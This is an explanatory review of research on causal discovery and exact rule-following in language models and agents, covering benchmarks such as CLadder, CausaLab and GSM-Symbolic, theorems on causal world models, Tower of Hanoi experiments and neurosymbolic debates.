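Someone who only sees A and B go on together can't tell these rules apart, even after a thousand repetitions. Putting A on alone leaves the machine dark, which rules out the first and third rules. Putting B on alone then distinguishes the remaining rules. If the machine stays dark again, it needs both A and B.

### Causal questions in text

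The early tests gave language models all the evidence in writing. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 items. Each item lists which variables correlate and proposes a causal conclusion, and the model judges whether the conclusion follows. A correlation between A and B doesn't by itself imply that A causes B. But if A and B each correlate with C and not with each other, and there are no other variables, C must be an effect of both.

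*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen models, including GPT-4, scored near chance on causal reasoning questions. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reports that training on such questions helped only while the names and wording stayed similar to those used in training.

Part of the problem was that the models didn't follow a suitable procedure. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led five models step by step through the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. The algorithm first links every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, or that become independent when other variables are held fixed. Finally, it works out which causal directions the remaining pattern requires. All five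 models improved, and the results held up when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording.

CLadder, also from 2023, has about 10,000 questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that even the best models of the time made systematic errors on interventions and counterfactuals. Each question supplies the causal graph and the numbers, so CLadder tests whether a language model can calculate with a causal model, not whether it can discover one.

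More recent results are better. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 models with people on 11 tasks in which two independent causes share an effect. For example, either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn. If the lawn is wet, learning that it rained should lower your estimate of the chance that the sprinkler was on. People tend to lower their estimate too little, while most of the models followed the rules of probability more closely. People's answers weren't necessarily worse, because they may have been allowing for causes that the question left out.

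### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that a language model can answer causal questions correctly without any causal reasoning. Its training text contains many sentences such as "smoking causes cancer", so it can learn that these words go together and repeat the fact when asked. The model has learned a correlation between statements about causes, and the people who wrote those statements did the causal reasoning. The researchers conjecture that this explains the models' successes, although in their experiments models were often poor even at repeating such facts.

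Asking a model more questions about smoking can't settle whether it reasons about causes or repeats what it has read, because it would give the same answers either way. The argument that models only repeat causal claims from text predicts that they will fail when experimenters invent a mechanism that no text describes. But text also describes how people run experiments, and a model could learn that procedure and apply it to something new.

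In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues found that agents trained only on recorded data can, in principle, learn strategies for finding out what causes what. The agents could experiment only when tested. Explanations in the training data helped them learn these strategies. The settings were simplified, and the researchers expect training that involves acting to produce more robust strategies.

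### Agents with a blicket detector

*Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that causal reasoning was the weakest area for Google's LaMDA model on tests based on child psychology. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues let newer models move objects on and off a simulated detector. The models usually found "or" rules, where any one of the right objects is enough to activate the detector, but had trouble with "and" rules. Human adults show the same bias when they judge from evidence someone else has chosen, and young children show it less.

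A small addition to the harness largely fixed this. Each model first proposed many possible rules. The harness removed duplicates, gave the remaining rules equal weight and prompted the model to choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough proposed rules, the models did as well on "and" rules as on "or" rules. The models' weights hadn't changed, so they could already represent "and" rules but weren't looking for them.

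*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with adults who chose their own tests. Two of the four objects mattered. The table shows how often each identified both those objects and the rule.

| | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33% | 100% |

The researchers write that even strong models generally do worse than the top human performers on "and" rules. But they chose those people for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and when it succeeded on an "and" rule it needed about as many tests (10.4 compared with 11.2).

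People and models both needed more tests for "and" rules, probably because they usually started with single objects. Testing the four objects one at a time reveals the answer under an "or" rule. Under an "and" rule, those four tests all leave the machine dark, and 11 combinations of two or more objects remain possible. A learner who instead left out a different one of the four objects each time would solve the "and" rule in four tests, since the machine goes dark only when a necessary object is missing.

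### When the rule changes

Alderete and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always solved the standard versions of the task. They then tested a version in which the rule changed without warning. The machine needed A and B at first, but after it had lit up a set number of times, it needed C, D and E instead.

They tested the model alone and with two additions. The first was a four-phase plan: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the evidence, and verify. The second was a smaller model that checked for evidence that an established rule had stopped working. When it found some, the harness notified the agent that the rule seemed to have changed and added a phase for investigating the change. Each version had 50 attempts.

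| Version | Correct overall | Stopped just as the rule changed | Correct after seeing the new rule at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70% | 14% | 73% |
| With phases | 68% | 28% | 94% |
| With phases and monitor | 90% | 6% | 95% |

The phases improved the agent's reasoning about the new rule. But they also made it explore enough to trigger the change more often, and it then tended to submit the old answer before noticing the change. With the monitor, it usually continued instead of submitting that answer. The phases alone didn't raise the overall score, but the full system scored 20 points more than the model alone. The monitor works by adding phases to the plan, so the researchers didn't test it alone, and we can't calculate an interaction effect.

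This is weak evidence of general causal learning because the researchers designed the monitor for rule changes. They also wrote monitors for machines that work only 70% of the time and machines that depend on the order of the objects. On the unreliable machine, the full system scored 73% and the model alone scored 77%, even though the monitor often detected the unreliability. On the order-dependent machine, the full system scored 30% and the model alone scored 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

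### Identifying a hidden machine

*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) used machines whose internal states the agent couldn't see. Each machine reads a string of a's and b's, moves from state to state, and accepts or rejects the string. The agent can ask whether the machine accepts a given string, or propose a complete description of the machine. If the description is wrong, the agent gets a string for which the description gives the wrong answer.

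Gemini 3.1 Pro needed three proposals to identify a machine that accepts any string containing the letter b. It first proposed "reject everything", then "accept everything", and finally the right answer. TTT, a classic algorithm for this problem, took nine queries.

The TTT algorithm did far better than the models on larger machines. Gemini solved 85% of the machines with four or five states, but no model solved more than 25% of those with eight or nine. TTT solved all of them, although the models were allowed twice as many queries as the better of two classic algorithms.

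To find the cause of each failure, the researchers then gave the model's evidence to algorithms that learn from a fixed set of examples. If one of them could work out the machine, the model had enough evidence but had reasoned badly. If none could, the model had chosen poor queries. The models failed in both ways, but poor queries caused a smaller share of the stronger models' failures. After about 60 queries, about 20% of even the most consistent model's queries were ones it could have answered from earlier results.

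These scores probably underestimate what a complete system can do. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each query, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness had done, and the agents couldn't run code. A model that can write programs might simply write TTT. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which tests newer agents on a harder problem, suggests that tools don't remove the difficulty. Its agents send signals into the pins of a hidden circuit, watch the outputs and try to rebuild the circuit. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 21 of 54 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 20, while the best of four other models managed 7. Guidance about the circuit's function raised Astra's total only to 25.

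### Predicting without understanding

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a simulated laboratory where hidden equations connect a crystal's properties, such as temperature and radiation, to its resonance frequency. The agent studies earlier records and runs experiments on one crystal, then predicts the frequency of another. It also states which properties affect which. A program generates each set of equations at random, so the agent can't have memorized the answer.

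The researchers scored the stated arrows with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × correct arrows / (arrows stated + true arrows)

GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 0.47 on graphs with six variables when it could only observe. An agent would get that score if it stated nine arrows, four of them correct, and the true graph had eight. GPT-5.2 still predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time. When it could also experiment, its F1 score rose to 0.80, but its predictions were correct only 80% of the time.

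This gap is understandable because an agent can predict the frequency using only the equation for the properties that affect it directly. For example, if temperature sets the frequency and radiation changes the temperature, the agent can read the temperature and ignore the radiation. It would need to know how radiation affects temperature only if someone asked what more radiation would do.

A series of informative experiments chosen in advance raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on four-variable graphs from 48% to 90%, but its F1 score fell. The agent apparently used the results to fit the equation and didn't work out the rest of the graph. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o also learned more when it chose its own tests, but those tests weren't consistently more informative for a Bayesian inference program that received the same results.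 Choosing a test may help mainly because the result bears on an idea the learner already has.

Agents in *CausaLab* also stopped too soon, leaving about half of their experiments unused. Failed runs tended to end with a theory that contradicted the agent's own data. Checking the theory against the data before answering raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 48% to 60%, or about six more correct answers out of 50. Replaying past moves had a similar benefit in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

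*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) found a similar split between success and understanding in tasks based on published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. Some agents found promising designs but couldn't predict which untested designs would work. Others could rank untested designs but found too few good ones.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that accurately predicted the paths of planets had learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance. They gave the network a little data on predicting forces and examined how it extrapolated. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict the forces correctly, but this one got them wrong, and the formula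 that best described its predictions made no physical sense.

A planet's path is close to an ellipse, so a network can continue it by learning the shape. The network would need more than the shape, such as Newton's law, to predict how the path would change if the Sun's mass doubled. The result therefore somewhat supports LeCun's view that a system needs a model that predicts the effects of actions.

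This result doesn't show that large language models lack such knowledge, because the network was only about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and learned only from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the network failed and points to inductive biases, a network's built-in preferences for some patterns over others. A different design might find the law from similar data.

### What the theorems prove

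In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that adapts well enough to a wide range of changes must have learned a causal model. They did this by showing how to recover the model from the agent's decisions.

Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether a lamp is on. We tell it that someone has either set a switch to "up", with probability p, or forced the lamp off. If the lamp lights with probability q when the switch is up, the chance that it is on is pq, so the best guess changes from "off" to "on" when pq passes one half. If the agent changes its guess at p = 0.625, q is 0.8. We then repeat this with the switch down. If the agent now changes its guess at p = 0.833, q is 0.6. The two values of q differ, so we can tell from the agent's guesses alone that the switch affects the lamp.

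The theorem applies this idea to whole networks of causes. It makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't influence the things that determine its reward, just as guessing doesn't affect the lamp.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent decides optimally after every possible mixture of local interventions, which are changes to a variable that don't depend on the other variables.

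For almost all such tasks, one can then use the agent's decisions to recover the full causal graph, and the probabilities, of everything that affects its reward. The exceptions depend on finely tuned coincidences. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible reward, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causes. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find near-optimal decisions.

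*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, covers agents whose actions change their environment. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, that the probabilities of moving between them are fixed, and that every state can be reached from every other. If an agent comes close to the best possible success rate on a wide range of goals that take many steps, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each next state.

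Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. We offer the agent a choice between two goals for its next 100 presses: the door opens more than k times, or it opens at most k times. A capable agent prefers the first goal until k reaches about 70, so we can estimate the probability from the point where it switches. The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals cover more presses. An agent that only cares about its next step can be optimal without knowing such probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best.

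Neither theorem shows that any existing system has an accurate causal model. To apply them, someone would have to show that the system does nearly as well as possible under all those changes or on all those goals, and tests like *CausaLab* cover only a few. High scores in familiar conditions don't show this, as the orbit network illustrates.

The theorems also don't establish where the causal model is or how the agent got it. In a composite system, it could be in the language model's weights, in a program the agent wrote, or divided between them. The theorems do imply that a system without an accurate causal model will do badly after some change or on some goal, however well it has done so far.

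### Adding a causal-discovery algorithm

Language models and causal-discovery algorithms have different weaknesses. Suppose measurements from many mountain sites show that altitude, temperature and snow depth are all correlated, but that altitude and snow depth are independent among sites with the same temperature. The PC algorithm removes the direct link between altitude and snow depth, but it can't distinguish between three graphs that fit the data equally well: altitude affects temperature, which affects snow depth; snow depth affects temperature, which affects altitude; or temperature affects both. A language model can supply the fact that temperature doesn't affect altitude, which leaves only the first graph. Without the data, the model might add a direct arrow from altitude to snow depth.

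When a language model is combined with a causal discovery algorithm, its ability to recite causal facts is useful, so the objection that it only repeats its training text matters less. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the PC algorithm combined with a language model did better than either alone on data generated from linear equations, with both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) tested a combined system by removing one part at a time. Results got worse on both datasets without the language model, and also when the model had no descriptions of the variables.

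These experiments show that each part contributes, but they lack a baseline such as a random graph, so they don't measure the interaction effect. The benefit may also vary a lot by subject. In *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025), a method called LLM-first had an F1 score of 0.72 on one dataset with nine variables and 0.18 on another with eight.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) argues against letting a language model influence the result. Some discovery algorithms have guarantees, under stated assumptions, about the graphs they find, and a false claim from the model can undermine those guarantees. *CauScientist* (2026) describes a compromise in which both the algorithms and the model propose graphs, and statistical evidence constrains the choice. This is similar to checking a language model's plan with an outside program, but the check is weaker. Data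 can show that a direct link between altitude and snow is false, but not that an arrow points the wrong way when both directions fit equally well, which is when the algorithm most needs the model's help.

An experiment can settle those cases. In *IGDA* (2025), a language model predicts a causal graph and uses its uncertainty to choose which arrows to test. It then uses each yes-or-no result to revise its predictions about neighboring arrows. On eight real-world graphs, this method often did better than every alternative tested, including a leading numerical method. It also did well on a graph of protein interactions that was too new for the model to have memorized. The model's training data may still have covered the individual proteins, but the experiments could correct any errors that came from that data.

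## Symbolic manipulation: following exact rules over many steps

A system that has found a rule still has to apply it correctly. Symbolic manipulation means applying exact rules to symbols regardless of what they stand for, as in algebra, logic or running a program. Someone who solves x + 3 = 8 by subtracting 3 from both sides can solve y + 417 = 902 the same way. Computers follow such rules billions of times a second with almost no errors. A language model instead samples each token from a probability distribution, so there is nearly always some chance that it will pick a wrong one.

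Even a tiny error rate matters over many steps. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing s steps is pˢ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. To complete 1,000 steps 99% of the time, it can make only about one error in 100,000 steps. A system that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than this calculation predicts.

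### School maths with the details changed

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use the same method when a problem's details change. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing numbers lowered accuracy more than changing names did, and accuracy fell further as the questions gained extra conditions.

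The best-known test by Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered one small model's accuracy by more than 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

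Later work weakened both results. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change between the original and new versions for only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and allowing for this explained half of those eight changes. A real change can fail to reach statistical significance, especially with only 100 original questions. But all 21 models answered versions of the same 100 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be.

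*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a repeat of the kiwi test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original questions had not been released, so Opus wrote new clauses meant to be irrelevant. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 usable clauses to be irrelevant. One it rejected mentioned that the same bags had held a different weight last season. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study when all the clauses were included, but with only the 117 irrelevant ones it fell by 0 to 2 points, which could be chance. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so newer models don't explain the difference.

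The filter may have made the test too easy, because it used a model to select clauses that a model could recognise as irrelevant. Ambiguity also does little to excuse the kiwi answer, since most people would count a small kiwi as a kiwi. Still, the large drops reported in 2024 are no longer good evidence about current models.

### Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller toward the top. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the others on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

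In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models from early 2025. The models had no tools and had to write out every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and then fell to nearly zero. The models also reasoned less on the hardest puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help, which suggests that they had trouble following the method, not just finding it.

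The paper drew several objections. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), whose text Claude Opus mostly wrote, mainly objects to the limit on output length. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows solutions for up to 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models stop early to avoid an overly long list, and he quotes one model's output as an example. This explains unfinished lists but not illegal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255.

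Lawsen was right that another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The original study had marked models wrong for failing to solve these cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases from a later version, but the models they tested had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

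The collapse may also come from small errors adding up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a version of the Tower of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy fell in the way a model of accumulating random errors predicted, so the paper attributes the collapse to those errors rather than to a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues had objected that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, but a model that always picks its most likely token can still pick a wrong one.

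Claude's error rate must have been higher on the longer puzzle, perhaps because it had more text to keep track of. If it had made one error every 40 moves whatever the puzzle's size, it would have solved the five-disk puzzle only about half the time.

Researchers also disagreed about tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who sets an integration problem wants to see whether the student, rather than software, can integrate.

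Models released since then can follow rules for longer, though probably not indefinitely. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and still reports a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi once solutions become long enough. But in the planning experiments, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools. A model that made an error every 40 steps on average would have practically no chance of completing a plan that long, and one that made an error every 1,000 steps would succeed about 18% of the time.

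### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no long reasoning (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). Their harness made a separate call to the model for each move, giving it the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position.

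The harness asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, errors are independent, and each call is right 99% of the time. For every sequence of votes that gives the right answer the win, there is a mirror-image sequence that gives it to the wrong one. The winning answer has k extra votes, and each is 99 times less likely to be wrong than right, so the mirror-image sequence is 99ᵏ times less likely. The chance of accepting the wrong answer is therefore

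1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Going from k = 3 to k = 4 raises the average number of calls per move only from about 3.1 to 4.1. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and made no errors in the entire run. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success.

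Voting and splitting up the task depend on each other. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make a perfect run practically impossible without voting. If the task weren't split, the harness would have to vote on complete solutions, almost none of which would be correct. If neither technique works alone, their interaction effect is nearly 100 points, among the largest possible.

The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that on one unusual move the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A single call would be right 40% of the time, but voting with k = 3 would be right only 23% of the time. One such move could ruin the run. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model repeatedly got some moves wrong, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often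 wrong.

*LEAD* (2026) notes that when each step is isolated in a call that sees only the current state, the call can't accumulate errors from earlier text. In Meyerson and colleagues' tests, the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. But an isolated call also can't notice that an earlier move was wrong, because it doesn't see the history.

The researchers supplied most of the decomposition. They made each move one step, chose what information each call would receive and put the strategy in every prompt. Supplying the strategy helped less, since models most often suggest the same one when asked. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, or working out how to solve a problem, from execution, and set out to test only execution. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had agents split the problem themselves and vote on how to do it. They describe the results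 as promising.

Many tasks are harder to divide. Two calls can agree on the next disk to move, but ten good lawyers might write ten different opening sentences for the same letter, so the harness couldn't simply count matching answers. The million-step system is evidence that a composite system can execute a known procedure very reliably, but little evidence that such a system can find the procedure for an unfamiliar task.

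### Symbols inside the network

A language model may also learn some symbol processing of its own. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for it in Llama3-70B, using sequences of arbitrary words that follow one of two rules: the third word repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). After two examples, the model completed a new sequence correctly 95% of the time. Psychologists have used the same kind of task to argue that people process symbols.

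The researchers identified three groups of attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another:

- **Symbol abstraction heads** represent a word by its role, A or B.
- **Symbolic induction heads** use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
- **Retrieval heads** find the word that fills that role in the new sequence.

The researchers tested whether a head represents the role or only the word by copying internal activity from one prompt into another. This simplified version uses one example instead of two.

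| Rule | Example | New sequence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cat, dog, cat | cup, red, … | cup |
| ABB | dog, cat, cat | red, cup, … | cup |

The third word is "cat" in both examples. If the activity there represents only the word, copying it from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should change nothing. If it represents the role, the network should repeat the second word and answer "red". A copied answer would be an unlikely explanation for "red", which is wrong in both original prompts. Copying the activity did push the model toward the answer expected if the activity represents the role.

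The team also found that removing the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while removing the least important heads from the same layers made little difference until almost none were left. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats this as evidence that symbolic structure can emerge before engineers add any symbolic component.

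The heads' outputs only approximated true symbols, because they still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why a model's reasoning can vary with the subject matter. The test also covers a rule applied only once, so it doesn't show that the mechanism would stay accurate through a thousand steps.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch. They then swapped the internal representation of a role and measured how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. The answer almost never switched with 200 training examples and always switched with 100,000. A larger vocabulary and more rules had similar effects. Even a plain network without attention reached 100%, so varied training data seems to matter more than the network's design.

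Li and Webb's experiments also show why a high score can mislead. In some training sets, certain words appeared only in role A and others only in role B. The networks scored nearly 100% on new sequences of the same kind. But when the vocabulary was small, they failed on sequences with the roles reversed, because they had learned which words go in which role instead of the rule. Like the larger model, the small networks had symbol abstraction heads, but they applied the rule differently.

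### Handing the work to a code interpreter

A code interpreter avoids this imprecision. A variable in Python works the same way whether it holds a number of kiwis or a disk, and a loop is as reliable on its millionth pass as on its first. The model only has to write a correct program. Suppose it does so 95% of the time and gets 99.9% of steps right when it works by hand. Working by hand is then more reliable only for tasks of up to 51 steps.

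Brooker argues in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* that the performance of the whole system matters more than whether a model can play Tower of Hanoi alone. In one of his examples, a model writes a line of code to count the letter r in a string. He estimates that a better model could count them itself at about a million times the cost. The model and the code together can do something neither could do alone, though that is a weak standard.

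In an Amazon product that Brooker describes, a language model extracts rules from documents and facts from an answer. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks that they agree. Brooker works for Amazon and gives no scores. As with plans, the check is only as good as the model's translation. If a policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and the model writes "30 days of purchase", the solver will check answers against the wrong rule.

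Długosz and colleagues found that, for two small models, changing the details of maths questions had a significant effect with some ordinary-language prompts but not when the models wrote Python for an interpreter to run, so arithmetic was probably part of the problem. They also cite earlier work in which larger numbers disrupted the reasoning behind the code, which an interpreter can't fix.

### A system without a neural network

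In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far symbolic methods can go alone. Their 2026 system, AlexNot, has no neural network. It tackles ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

AlexNot searches for a short, human-readable program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It favors programs that compress the examples well, with both the program and its errors kept small. For example, if every shape in a puzzle falls to the bottom, "move each shape down until something stops it" is much shorter than a list of every cell that changes. The search evolves programs by altering and selecting candidates, and hand-written pattern detectors guide it toward basic ideas such as movement and counting.

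AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 each. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the previous year's contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of the contest site Kaggle, and Case and Danger conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone.

These scores, 18 points apart, come from different test sets, the public puzzles and the leaderboard puzzles, so the gain from combining the systems should be measured against NVARC alone on the leaderboard. Even a gain on the same puzzles might come only from the two systems solving different ones, as with Wu's method and AlphaGeometry. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept, not as a reason to abandon neural networks.

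### Marcus and neurosymbolic AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that standard neural networks would not reliably generalise rules to new cases. He thought minds need machinery for manipulating symbols, including variables that can hold any value. He has long advocated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with such machinery. In 2025 he argued that AI companies had vindicated this approach without admitting it, because their best systems relied on code interpreters and, in AlphaGeometry's case, a symbolic engine.

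The evidence supports part of this. Interpreters, Lean and plan checkers are all symbolic, and they are far more reliable than a language model alone for long exact computations. But if "neurosymbolic" covers any neural network that can run Python, it covers nearly every current agent and is too broad to give much guidance on how to build one.

The main reply is that general models learn to use the symbolic part or to do without it. AlphaGeometry's engineers wrote its geometric rules by hand, whereas an interpreter is a general-purpose tool, and the model determines what to program with it. In one ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route finder and combat solver. Models needed no outside symbolic system for the olympiad proofs in ordinary language or the planning problems with random names.

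This reply draws on Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. Brooker sees no conflict between that lesson and giving models tools. In his view, an interpreter gives a model access to what computer science has discovered without building in a theory of how people think.

Yang and colleagues' results partly support both sides. They count against the claim that a network needs built-in symbolic machinery, since Llama learned something similar from text. They also fit Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 claim that human-like thought depends on some kind of symbol processing. Marcus could accept that a network might learn such machinery and still point out that what it learned is imprecise.

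The case for keeping an external code interpreter is strongest when a task needs many exact steps. At 10 tokens per move, a model would have to write more than 10 million tokens to list every move in the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A program of a few lines can do this in seconds, so even a model that could solve the puzzle without the interpreter would have little reason to.
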